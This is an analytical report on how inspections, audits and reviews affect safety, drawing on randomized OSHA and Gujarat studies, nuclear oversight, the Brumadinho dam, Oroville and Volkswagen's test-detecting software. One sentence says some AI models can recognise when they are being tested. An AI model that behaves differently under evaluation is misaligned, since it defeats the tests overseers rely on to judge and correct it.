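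FirstEnergy would also have lost income immediately from an early shutdown, and TEPCO would have had to pay for defences against a wave that might never come. People living nearby, meanwhile, carried much of the risk of waiting. The regulators could expect a dispute with the company if they acted, but waiting would cause them trouble only if something went wrong.

A rough calculation shows why delaying the shutdown at Davis-Besse could look attractive. Suppose electricity sold for $30 a megawatt-hour and core damage would have cost $100 billion. In the extra seven weeks, the plant could produce about a million megawatt-hours, worth $30 million. With a 5-in-a-million chance of core damage, the expected cost of an accident was only $500,000. That cost would have exceeded the value of the electricity only if the true risk was more than 60 times the estimate, and the NRC had not worked out how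 far off the estimate might be.

The NRC's guidelines avoid this kind of bargain by limiting the risk itself, and the risk from the delay exceeded those limits. But the guidelines were for licence changes, and nothing required the agency to shut the plant when the estimated risk was too high. The delay was also expensive for the company, although most of the damage was already done. FirstEnergy spent about $640 million on the two-year shutdown and preparations to restart.

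Davis-Besse had to shut down if someone found a leak, but finding one required shutting down the reactor first. At Fukushima, the guidelines did not specify what an operator had to do, or how soon, if a new estimate showed the sea rising above the level of the site. By 2004, the NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after discovering control-room staff asleep on duty, which it could prove while the reactor was running.

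## Do inspections reduce accidents and injuries?

An inspection makes a site safer only if someone fixes the hazards the inspector finds, or if managers take more care because an inspector might come. To measure this effect, researchers have to compare inspected sites with similar uninspected ones, but in ordinary records the two groups are seldom similar.

Regulators send inspectors where they expect trouble. Sites with many inspections therefore tend to have many accidents, and a simple comparison between sites could suggest that inspections cause injuries. Comparing the same site before and after a visit can make inspections look more effective than they are, because an inspection often follows an unusually bad year and the next year would probably have been better anyway.

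Figures in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) show how large this second error could be. They cover cases in which an injured or sick employee missed work, changed jobs or had to do restricted duties. American workplaces above an official danger threshold averaged 19.1 such cases per 100 full-time workers in one year and 9.5 four years later, although only 30% had a planned inspection in between. Below the threshold, the average fell only from 5.4 to 5.1.

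### A random list in California

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoids this problem by studying firms in high-injury industries that California regulators had chosen at random for inspection. A bad year therefore could not explain why a firm was chosen. The researchers identified 409 such firms from 1996 to 2006. They did not know which other firms had been in the draw, so they matched each one with an uninspected firm in the same industry and region.

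The researchers then compared the change in injuries at inspected firms with the change at firms that were not inspected. For example, if injuries fell from 10 to 8 a year at inspected firms and from 10 to 9 at the others, the estimated effect would be one fewer injury a year. In the actual data, inspections reduced injuries by about 9% and the cost of compensation claims by 26%. The researchers found no effect on jobs, sales or firm survival.

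In a review under the same title, the Department of Labor rated this evidence only "moderate" because regulators had selected the inspected firms at random, but not the comparison group. That group may have included firms that regulators selected for inspection but inspectors never visited. Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

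### A threshold and a lottery

From 1999 to 2014, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran a programme that collected injury records from tens of thousands of workplaces a year and listed those with the highest rates for inspection. Workplaces just above the threshold for the main list were much like those just below it, but their chance of an inspection was 22.7 percentage points higher. Li and Singleton used this jump to estimate what an inspection does:

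effect of an inspection = change in injury rate at the threshold / change in chance of inspection at the threshold

For instance, if the injury rate drops by 0.4 at the threshold, dividing by 0.227 gives about 1.8 fewer cases per inspection. The study found a similar reduction of 1.8 cases per 100 full-time workers, or about 20%, in the first calendar year after the inspections. It used 154,808 pairs of records from 61,702 workplaces.

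The estimate is uncertain despite the large sample. Few workplaces were close enough to the threshold to be useful, and the margin of error was wide. Li and Singleton found no significant effect on the total number of cases, or on the more serious cases a year or two later. Their three separate estimates, for manufacturing, health services and other industries, were all smaller than the overall figure, and none was significant. Summit Consulting had earlier used the same method on one year of data and found almost no effect, and Li and Singleton got a similar result when they used only that year.

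The same programme also selected workplaces by lottery. Many of OSHA's 81 area offices could not visit every workplace on their lists, so they entered the number they could manage and software picked that many at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, compared the selected workplaces with those passed over. This is a better test than the California study because the researchers knew which workplaces had been in the draw. Their sample covered 2001 to 2010, with 6,977 selections for inspection and 9,164 workplaces left out. They concluded that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

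Arnold Ventures, a funder of the research, reports a smaller effect in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Under the researchers' preregistered analysis plan, selection for inspection led over four years to 3% fewer injuries that kept people off work. The *p*-value was 0.07, so if inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time.

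The lottery did not fully determine which workplaces were inspected, which explains part of the gap between 3% and 9%. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the workplaces selected, and they visited 24% of the others within the next three years. Dividing 3% by the 56-percentage-point difference gives an effect of about 5% per inspection. The rest of the gap must come from other differences between the analyses, such as the longer period. The evidence for some effect is fairly good, but 9% looks like the upper end of what the lottery data support.

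Employers reported their own injury counts, which could bias the result either way. After an inspection, an employer might keep better records and so appear more dangerous, or hide injuries to avoid another inspection. Johnson and colleagues focused on serious injuries partly because employers report them more reliably, and they note that OSHA's audits had found little misreporting. The California study used insurance claims instead and also found fewer injuries.

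Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. They calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting those workplaces, and nearly that many by inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries. The gains were similar when they used only information OSHA would have had at the time. But they calculated these gains from past data, and inspectors did not follow the new plan.

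### Extra inspections in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat had a more disappointing result. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. The regulator also had to assign the extra visits at random. Inspections at the other plants continued as usual, so the comparison measured the effect of the extra visits.

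Compliance with pollution limits improved only slightly at the plants chosen for extra inspections, although Duflo and colleagues report that these plants were more than twice as likely to receive an inspection and a citation. The regulator was no more likely to catch extreme polluters.

The regulator had apparently been sending inspectors to many of the right places already. Under its usual system, half the plants received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Random visits went more often to ordinary plants, where inspectors had less to find. Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of how the regulator and the plants behaved, then simulated other policies. In the simulations, visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. This figure depends on the model, but it fits the experiment's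 weak result. The regulator's choices were still far from ideal because it had poor information about each plant's pollution.

### Why the results differ

Random inspections went to different kinds of site in the United States and India. OSHA's software chose randomly from workplaces already listed as the most dangerous. Those on the main list averaged 12.8 cases per 100 full-time workers, compared with 2.3 across private industry, so even a randomly chosen workplace had plenty to fix. In Gujarat, the extra visits included many ordinary plants, and the regulator was already visiting the worst ones often.

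Penalties probably mattered too. Li and Singleton estimate that an OSHA inspection near the threshold led to about five citations and $6,156 in fines, in 2009 dollars. In Gujarat, regulation was costly mainly for extreme polluters, and Duflo and colleagues estimated in a 2014 version of their paper that an average inspection cost a plant in the treatment group about half as much as one in the control group. The extra visits may have had little effect because managers had little to fear from them, partly because the visits found fewer extreme violations. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of weak penalties from the effect of finding fewer extreme violations. An earlier experiment in Gujarat reduced pollution by removing auditors' conflicts of interest, so plants there could respond to pressure.

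The outcomes are also hard to compare. A guard on a machine may keep preventing injuries for years after one visit, whereas pollution controls often cost money to run every day, and a manager can turn them off when the inspector leaves. Compliance is a cruder measure than an injury count, because a plant that cuts its emissions from four times the limit to twice the limit still counts as noncompliant despite the large improvement.

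The OSHA and Gujarat research both suggest that knowing where harm is greatest can matter as much as the number of inspections. Neither shows whether experienced officials choose sites better than a good statistical formula does.

### Do the results apply to catastrophes?

Reactor meltdowns are far too rare for a similar study. If better inspection halved a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 per reactor, researchers would need about 500,000 years of reactor operation under each kind of inspection to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. They would expect about 50 meltdowns with the existing inspections and 25 with the better ones. Collecting that much data from 94 reactors would take more than 10,000 years. Detecting a 9% reduction would take nearly 40 times as long.

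Any conclusion about catastrophes therefore has to rest on an argument about causes. The workplace studies support the view that inspections backed by penalties make managers fix faults that inspectors can see and recognise. Such faults should include a fire door wedged open or an emergency pump that does not start. If a disaster would require such a fault, regular inspection probably makes the disaster less likely, though the studies do not show by how much.

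The 9% figure does not apply to the risk of a meltdown or a dam failure. Many injuries come from ordinary hazards that hurt somebody fairly often, so inspectors and employers learn what to look for. A catastrophe may come from a design error that nobody has noticed, or from a hazard like the Fukushima tsunami, which managers had discussed but put off addressing. Inspectors could reduce a plant's injuries by removing hundreds of ordinary hazards without addressing either of these. Li and Singleton warn that their result does not extend even to workplaces far from the threshold.

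A low injury rate is also poor evidence that a site is safe from disaster. The Center for Progressive Reform, in *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, points out that choosing sites by injury rate misses firms with conditions that "have not yet caused grave harm". Johnson and colleagues' targeting method has the same limitation because it needs data on many past injuries.

Extra inspections could still help prevent catastrophes, despite the weak result in Gujarat. The regulator there had some idea which plants polluted most, and the random visits made no use of that knowledge. A nuclear regulator has no record of past meltdowns at each plant to guide it, so it may lose less by sending some inspectors to places that its risk models rate as low-risk.

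### Evidence from nuclear plants

Studying smaller events at nuclear plants can give researchers somewhat more direct evidence about catastrophes. When Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque wrote *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* in 2017, they knew of only three earlier papers on how economic incentives affect nuclear safety and compliance. One was Feinstein's, which related undetected violations to abnormal occurrences.

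Bizet and colleagues studied the local commissions that French law has required at nuclear sites since 2006. Councillors, residents, environmental groups and plant workers' unions sit on these commissions, which question managers and publicise what they learn but cannot enforce safety rules. The commissions' budgets ranged from €4,000 to €198,000 a year. A local authority might give its commission more money because it distrusts the plant, so the researchers looked at funding changes that followed errors in the authorities' revenue forecasts. An authority that collected more revenue than it expected tended to give its commission more money later, probably for reasons unrelated to safety at the plant.

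The data covered 236 annual records from 50 reactors. An extra €1,000 for a commission led to about 0.13 more reported safety events per reactor per year, an increase of 1%. (Elsewhere, the paper gives €2,000 as the amount needed for the same 1% increase.) There was no significant change in automatic shutdowns, which operators cannot hide, or in the amount of electricity lost to unplanned stops. Apparently, the plants had become more open about their problems but did not have fewer of them.

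One result suggested a real improvement. Unplanned use of emergency safety systems, the study's closest measure to a precursor of a serious accident, fell by 0.028 per reactor per year for each extra €1,000 of budget. The researchers call this effect small, but it is about 13% of the average, which is hard to believe when budgets differed by more than €100,000. In a later version with data going back to 1978, *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance* (2020), Bizet and colleagues concluded that monitoring had "little or no direct effect on safety". The study is only indirect evidence about inspection because the commissions are not inspectors.

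Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tends to assign less experienced inspectors to plants farther from its regional offices. They estimate that doubling an inspector's experience raises the staff's scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper reported that the more distant plants also had more safety incidents. However, remote plants may differ in other ways, and a slightly higher training score does not establish that accident risk fell.

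Longer trends are even harder to interpret. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, in *Learning by Accident*, found that unplanned outages at American plants became much less likely after the reforms that followed the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Most such outages begin with an emergency shutdown, which puts heavy stress on equipment, so the improvement probably matters for safety. But the study compares the years before and after a whole set of reforms, so it cannot show how much inspection contributed.

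The NRC justifies its recent cut in routine inspection partly by citing nuclear plants' better performance since 2000 (*Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). But the plants achieved that record under the old level of inspection, so it is weak evidence of how they will perform with less. The NRC could have learned more by first reducing inspection at some randomly chosen plants and comparing their emergency shutdowns and precursor events with those at the rest.

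## Does it matter who pays the inspector and whether the visit is expected?

A regulator that inspects less relies more on checks by others, often third-party audits, which are done by a body that is neither the operator nor the regulator. In most of these audits, the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and knows the date of the visit. An auditor who wants repeat work has a reason to be lenient, and a company that expects a visit can tidy up first. Researchers have found that both effects can be large, although the best evidence comes from factories, hospitals and restaurants rather than reactors or dams.

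### Buying a clean report

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, the Indian state where the same researchers also studied extra inspections. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that are likely to pollute heavily to file an audit every year. Normally, each plant picked an auditor and agreed on a fee. The audit team then visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator.

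The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

The low fees suggested that some auditors were not doing the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. An auditor who had agreed on the result with the plant beforehand had no reason to pay for laboratory tests.

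The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed the rules for those plants in four ways.

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
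- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the usual system, without telling the auditors. The table shows the results for particulates, the dust and soot in boiler smoke. "Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

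| Share of particulate readings | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system, over the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Usual system, just under the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system, just under the limit | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 56% of repeat readings at the ordinary plants were within the limit, but auditors had reported that about 85% were. The researchers used this difference of 29 percentage points to measure false reports of compliance. The new rules cut it by 23 points, or about 80%. Roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in any one year, and adjusting for the missing audits lowers the reduction to 19 points.

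Auditors were more honest when the plants could not choose them. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The regulator seldom took severe action against plants slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. Honest reports apparently led plants to cut pollution where managers expected a serious penalty.

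The size of this effect is less certain than the change in reporting. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to about 0.11 standard deviations.

### Which change made auditors honest?

The experiment doesn't show how much each change mattered, because the researchers introduced them all together. They had too few plants to test each one separately, and expected some to be useless alone. For example, if a central fund paid the fee but plants still chose their auditors, lenient firms would still get more work. If the regulator assigned auditors but nobody repeated their measurements, a plant could offer a bribe at little risk.

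The higher fee probably did little by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper measurement added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the new fee was 21,000 rupees above the usual one. Without checks, an auditor could have taken the extra money and continued to invent figures.

Repeat measurements made falsifying reports much riskier. If each plant had a 20% chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who falsified reports at ten plants would have an 89% chance of being checked on at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Audit firms whose work had recently been checked also reported more accurately at plants under the usual system, perhaps because they realised they could be checked there too.

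Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus also helped. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible at once, so something else at the start of the second year might explain part of the jump.

Gujarat has since adopted some of the package. According to J-PAL, from March 2015 software assigned auditors at random and plants paid a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines required double-checks of the auditors' work. The plants still pay for their audits, but they can no longer shop for a lenient auditor or bargain over the fee. If the reform works as well as the experiment did, how auditors are chosen matters more than who pays them. Duflo and colleagues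 warn that the benefits could fade if, for example, the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

### The certificate at Brumadinho

A catastrophe can also follow a mistaken audit. The Brazilian mining company Vale kept tailings, the wet waste left after processing ore, behind a dam at its Córrego do Feijão mine near Brumadinho. Vale hired the German certification company TÜV SÜD to assess the dam, and TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary declared it stable. About four months later, on 25 January 2019, the dam collapsed and killed 270 people. Many accounts give the toll as 272 because they include two unborn babies.

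*Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees*, by the legal campaign group ECCHR, says that the subsidiary issued the certificate despite documented signs of serious structural risk. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which follows complaints against companies, gives the more specific allegation that TÜV SÜD's employees found that the dam did not reach the necessary stability factor, which compares the strength holding a slope in place with the forces pulling it down. They then allegedly switched to faulty calculation methods that gave a better result, instead of refusing the certificate.

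TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It said in a statement that it believed its Brazilian division and Vale had complied with the local laws and standards of the time, according to Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany* (2021).

The courts have not settled the matter. Costa (2026), in *Brumadinho tragedy case heads to court after seven years*, reported that nobody had yet been punished. Criminal hearings against employees of both companies began in Brazil on 23 February 2026 and should run into 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026). Agência Brasil (2026) reported that on 7 April a higher court reopened the case against Vale's former chief executive, which a regional court had dismissed in 2024 for lack of evidence.

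German prosecutors in Munich said in May 2026 that they expected to finish their own investigation by early 2027. About 1,400 claimants are also suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for around €600 million, according to *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026), published by their law firm, Pogust Goodhead. The court held three days of hearings in May and plans to take evidence from technical experts and witnesses.

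Brumadinho is much weaker evidence about payment than the Gujarat experiment. Consultants paid by mine owners have certified many dams that did not collapse, and a regulator's own engineers might have accepted the same calculation. If TÜV SÜD's defence is correct, the local standards were too weak, and an auditor with no tie to Vale could have reached the same result by following them. The case looks much more like Gujarat if the allegation about the method is correct, because auditors there produced figures that kept their clients within the limit.

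A repeat check would also be harder for a dam. Pollution can be measured again ten days later, but nobody can test a dam's stability by making it fail. A regulator could instead choose a second engineer to redo the calculation from the same data. This would reveal whether the first engineer had changed methods to get a favorable result, but it would not reveal a weakness that the data had missed.

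### A test that the car could recognise

The Gujarat results also depend on whether plants expected a visit. Auditors under both systems arranged their visits in advance, but the repeat measurements were unannounced. A plant could have run its filters or turned down its boiler for the auditor, so some "false" readings may have been accurate measurements taken on unusually clean days. Still, invention better explains most of the gap between the auditors' readings and the repeat measurements, because so many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit and auditors charged less than it cost to take them.

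Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test, so the company did not need to know the test date in advance. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of the cars in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

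Software can easily recognise a standard emissions test. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed, published schedule of speeds, so the wheels turn but the steering wheel hardly moves. One Volkswagen engineer admitted in his guilty plea that he and his colleagues turned to software that detects tests after realising, in about 2006, that their new engine could not satisfy both customers and stricter American rules.

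Testing more cars in the laboratory would have produced the same clean results, even if the cars had been chosen at random and without notice. The deception came to light because researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions during real driving and found that they differed from the laboratory results (Los Angeles Times, 2017). The software did not detect a test during these drives, so it left the emissions controls turned down.

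Even then, Volkswagen denied using such software until September 2015. F&I and Showroom, a trade magazine, quotes an internal message from the criminal complaint against a Volkswagen manager, which said that the ICCT, a transport research group, had "stupidly just published measurements" from outside the standard test. By about March 2015, American regulators had learned of the difference and had repeatedly asked the company to explain it. Some employees also destroyed documents, according to the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*.

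An inspector can arrive unannounced and still run a predictable test. Some cars can detect when they are being tested, and so can some AI models.

### Hospitals and kitchens under observation

People may also change their behaviour when they notice an inspector. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends inspectors for about a week every 18 to 36 months without announcing the date. Michael Barnett and colleagues (2017) compared patients admitted during these weeks with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. They used 2008–2012 records from 1,984 hospitals for patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans.

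Patients admitted during an inspection had a 30-day death rate of 7.03%, compared with 7.21% for those admitted in the surrounding weeks. Adjusting for differences between the patients narrowed the gap to 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be very small. Barnett and colleagues also drew 1,000 random sets of inspection dates, and the fall in deaths was larger for the real dates than for 99.5% of the random sets.

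At major teaching hospitals the adjusted gap was 0.38 points, a fall of about 6%. But the researchers found no significant change in one common hospital infection, in deaths after cardiac arrest or in two measures of patient safety, so it is unclear what the staff did differently. One of the researchers suggested that staff may have concentrated better while inspectors were watching, according to Harvard Medical School.

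The difference disappeared after the inspectors left. Inspectors therefore see a hospital that is slightly safer than usual, even though the visit is unannounced. The study may understate the effect, because a hospital that knew an inspection was due might already have been more careful in the weeks before.

Even a few minutes' warning seems to be enough for a restaurant to hide a good deal from inspectors. In *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, Makofske studied places where several food businesses share a site and inspectors visit them one after another. The first inspection is a surprise, but the other businesses probably hear that an inspector is in the building. The same business received 21% more penalty points and 31% more citations for critical violations when it was inspected first than when it was inspected later.

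Some of that gap may arise because inspectors also behave differently over the day. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cite fewer violations later in the day. The Counter, a food news site, reports that the number cited falls by 3.2% with each further inspection. At that rate, an inspector would need about six more visits to produce a 21% gap, so tiredness probably does not explain most of Makofske's result.

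Inspectors also cited 5.1% fewer violations when a visit might make them finish work late. Without these effects of the daily schedule, they might cite 9.9% more violations overall. Managers could cheaply catch some of these missed violations by limiting the number of inspections in a day.

*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the published version of the study, also found that inspectors cited more violations right after inspecting a place with poor compliance. Two equally clean kitchens can therefore receive different reports because of where the inspector went just before. Both scheduling effects add to the differences between inspectors seen in the bridge trials and the NRC's regional figures.

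### When payment and notice help

Despite the results from Gujarat, regulators have practical reasons to let operators pay for reviews. Duflo and colleagues explain in *Making environmental audits honest* that Gujarat introduced third-party audits partly because its regulator had too few staff to inspect plants as often as the rules required. A shortage of specialists is also one reason the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do certification work.

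Operators can also hire people who know their type of plant, and keep them long enough to learn its details. A newcomer might need months to understand a reactor's design records. Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's affairs. But an auditor who stays for years may become too close to the client, so the NRC moves its resident inspectors after seven years.

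Candour is harder to assess. Engineers may tell a consultant about doubts they would keep from an official who can fine their employer. That helps public safety only if someone then deals with the problem, and a consultant who depends on the client may agree to leave it out of the report. The studies described here do not measure how often engineers disclose such doubts or how often consultants omit them.

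A review can be thorough even when the company under review chooses the reviewer. PG&E proposed the firm that managed the independent check of Diablo Canyon, and the check was still thorough, but the NRC oversaw it so closely that PG&E and the firm had little chance to reach a quiet agreement.

Notice can also make an inspection more thorough. Inspectors could not have examined the nozzles at Davis-Besse by surprise, because the reactor had to be shut down first. Bridge inspectors may need a lift and a closed traffic lane. An operator with notice can gather its records and have the right engineers there to explain them, and its staff may find and fix some faults while they prepare. But notice also gives a dishonest company time to alter its records.

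Surprise matters more when the operator can hide the hazard quickly. Kitchen staff can clean a counter in minutes, and a plant manager can switch on a filter within hours. A wrong assumption in a seismic analysis will still be there after a month's notice, so a surprise visit would gain little and might leave the reviewer without the necessary documents. In Gujarat's experiment, plants could prepare for the main audit, but neither they nor their auditors knew which readings someone would come back to check.

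## Which features make a review thorough, and what do they cost?

A reviewer can be honest and independent, arrive unannounced, and still mostly repeat the last reviewer's report. Over nearly 45 years, outside engineers wrote eight safety reports on Oroville Dam in California. Reports described the rock under its main spillway as sound, although a construction-era map showed a wide band of rotten rock there. Engineers and regulators have tried several ways to make reviews more thorough. Each works better against some kinds of missed hazard than others, and each takes hours that inspectors could spend elsewhere.

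### Starting again from the original records

On 7 February 2017, water flowing down Oroville's main spillway got under the concrete floor and tore part of the floor away. While operators worked out what to do, the lake rose over the emergency spillway for the first time. The water cut into the hillside below so quickly that officials ordered about 180,000 people to leave.

FERC asked a panel of engineers how its own programme had missed the danger at the Oroville spillway. In *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes and Recommendations to Improve Effectiveness*, Hendron, Pinto and colleagues (2018) traced the failure to decisions made in 1966. The design called for a slab 15 inches (38 cm) thick, held down by steel bars set five feet (1.5 m) into sound rock. Near the point where the slab later failed, the builders met a band of weathered rock about 75 feet (23 m) wide. They dug only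 a foot or two below the planned level and set the bars in this soft material. The slab was less than half its planned thickness above the drains, and it cracked there within a month.

The 1970 geological map showed the soft ground. But participants in the dam owner's 2009 and 2014 workshops on how the dam might fail dismissed a failure of the spillway floor because the floor stood "on solid rock". Hendron and colleagues concluded that some or all of the outside consultants had relied on earlier consultants' summaries and never read the original geology reports.

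Engineers re-derive a design by starting with the boreholes, drawings and test results, working out for themselves whether the structure is strong enough, and only then reading what earlier reviewers concluded. This is the best way to catch a hazard that reviewers looked at but did not recognise. It can also cover parts of a structure that routine inspections leave out.

The evidence for reviewing original records comes mostly from individual cases. Oroville and Diablo Canyon show that the records contained the necessary facts. They are weaker evidence that a fresh team would have noticed those facts, because the Oroville panel already knew where the slab had broken. Records can also be missing. Oroville's owner could not find some of its original stability calculations, and engineers may have to drill to get information that missing records would have provided.

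When a review asks for a new analysis, the analysis also has to be done promptly. In 2014 the consultants at Oroville asked for new stability calculations for the gate structure and the emergency spillway. FERC accepted a schedule that put earthquake studies first, and the calculations were still not ready in February 2017.

### FERC's ten-year assessment

Under rules FERC adopted in December 2021, owners of the larger or more dangerous dams must still bring in independent engineers every five years, but every second visit is now a comprehensive assessment. The lighter inspection in between deals mainly with the dam's condition and recent performance. For the comprehensive assessment, the engineers must study the design, construction and earlier analyses closely enough to understand them fully, work through the ways the dam could fail, and analyse the risk. The owner must send FERC the proposed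 team's qualifications for approval in advance, which should prevent a single generalist from assessing a dam that needs a geologist.

This fits what went wrong at Oroville quite closely. Hendron and colleagues complained that reviewers focused too much on process and too little on detailed engineering. They also found that the owner wrongly equated regulatory compliance with safety. One report had covered several large dams and their associated structures, and the panel thought so much material had encouraged a cursory reading.

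The rule has weaknesses, though. The owner still hires the engineers, and because they read the earlier reports as part of the job, they may accept an old mistake before forming their own view. A flaw may also go up to ten years without a close look. The first full cycle will run into the 2030s, and until then there will be little evidence on whether the assessments find more than the old reports did.

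As a further check, the panel had proposed that each year FERC pick five to ten dams with recently completed reports and have a standing board of senior engineers review the reports and discuss them with the owners. This would cost much less than repeating every review, and no owner would know in advance whether its report would be chosen.

### Reading only what is new

NRC engineering inspections have moved the other way, toward recent records. Under the NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025), inspectors were to choose test results, work orders and similar records issued since the last inspection of the same kind. This saves time if the earlier team did its work well. Inspectors also had to consult the drawings, design calculations and safety analysis for each component they examined, whatever their date, so they could still find a mistake from the 1970s.

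A pilot procedure ten years earlier, the NRC's *Design Bases Inspection (Team)* (2015), had required inspectors to look further back, reviewing the original purpose of the design and checking its assumptions, with their own calculations if necessary.

The NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026) replaced the 2025 version after a year, on 1 July 2026. Inspectors now concentrate on engineering work from the last four years, and they can ask the operator for lists of the calculations it has revised and the modifications it has made in that time. A calculation that has been wrong since 1972 and has never been revised would not be on either list.

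Inspectors might still find it if they chose the right pump and asked for its file, because the new procedure takes its methods from the older ones. But the NRC allows 44 hours to examine one component in depth, so a 175-hour inspection, done once every three years, could cover only about four.

### Following one system from end to end

A team can also examine one safety system across every discipline. For an emergency pump, it would check whether the tank holds enough water, whether the motor gets enough voltage when everything else starts at once, and whether an operator could reach the valve in time through a hot, dark room. Under the 2025 procedure, inspectors could ask operators to demonstrate such an action, and they were to keep the choice confidential so that nobody could rehearse it.

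Having a team examine one system in depth suits errors that arise when one group hands work to another, as at Diablo Canyon and in Boeing's flight-control software. Such errors can make a system fail even when no single specialist is wrong. The evidence that these teams find problems is fairly strong, since the NRC's electrical inspections of the early 1990s found hundreds of design-basis issues. However, there is no good comparison with what inspectors would have found if they had spread the same hours across many systems.

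Findings are more useful if someone checks other systems for the same problem, as the reviewers did at Diablo Canyon. Otherwise, an operator can fix the system the inspectors examined but leave the same mistake in others.

Large teams take up many inspector hours. NRC staff wrote in 2026 that engineering inspections took about a quarter of all the hours inspectors spent directly on reactor safety. The largest took 490 hours, and both regional offices and operators found them hard to schedule and support.

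### A second team that has not seen the answer

Repeating a review helps only if the second team could reach a different conclusion. Suppose each of eight reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing the soft rock at Oroville. If they work independently, the chance that all eight miss it is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. If the other seven copy the first reviewer's conclusion, the chance is still 70%.

The simplest way to keep the reviews separate is to give the second team the raw records and withhold the first team's conclusions until the second team has written its own. This helps catch hazards that the first team examined but misjudged, including cases where it had a reason to be lenient, but it doesn't help with hazards that appear in no record.

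The two-team comparisons described earlier support the idea, because each team found hazards that the other had missed. The repeat measurements in Gujarat also found far more pollution than the auditors had reported. But neither tested whether hiding the first result helps more than a second look alone. The evidence for that comes from Oroville and from Wanapum Dam in Washington State, where, according to Hendron and colleagues, consultants had apparently also accepted old summaries without going back to the design calculations.

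A full second review could nearly double the cost. Repeating a random fifth of the work, as the researchers in Gujarat did, costs much less and still gives the first team a reason to be careful.

### Better inspectors and other plants' accidents

Inspectors differ so much in skill that choosing better ones should help catch defects in plain view. The practical test that Campbell recommended for bridge inspectors would be fairly cheap, but the Purdue trials did not measure whether inspectors who pass such a test find more cracks at work.

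Testing people who review designs or management would be harder, because there is no set of reactors with known faults to test them on. A regulator could instead give them old case files with an error left in. The NRC has relied on training. In 2015 it gave inspectors guidance and training on which problems are serious enough to record, and its regions became noticeably more consistent. NRC staff say the effect is wearing off as people leave. In 2026 the commissioners ordered refresher training and asked staff to consider a formal way of checking whether training works.

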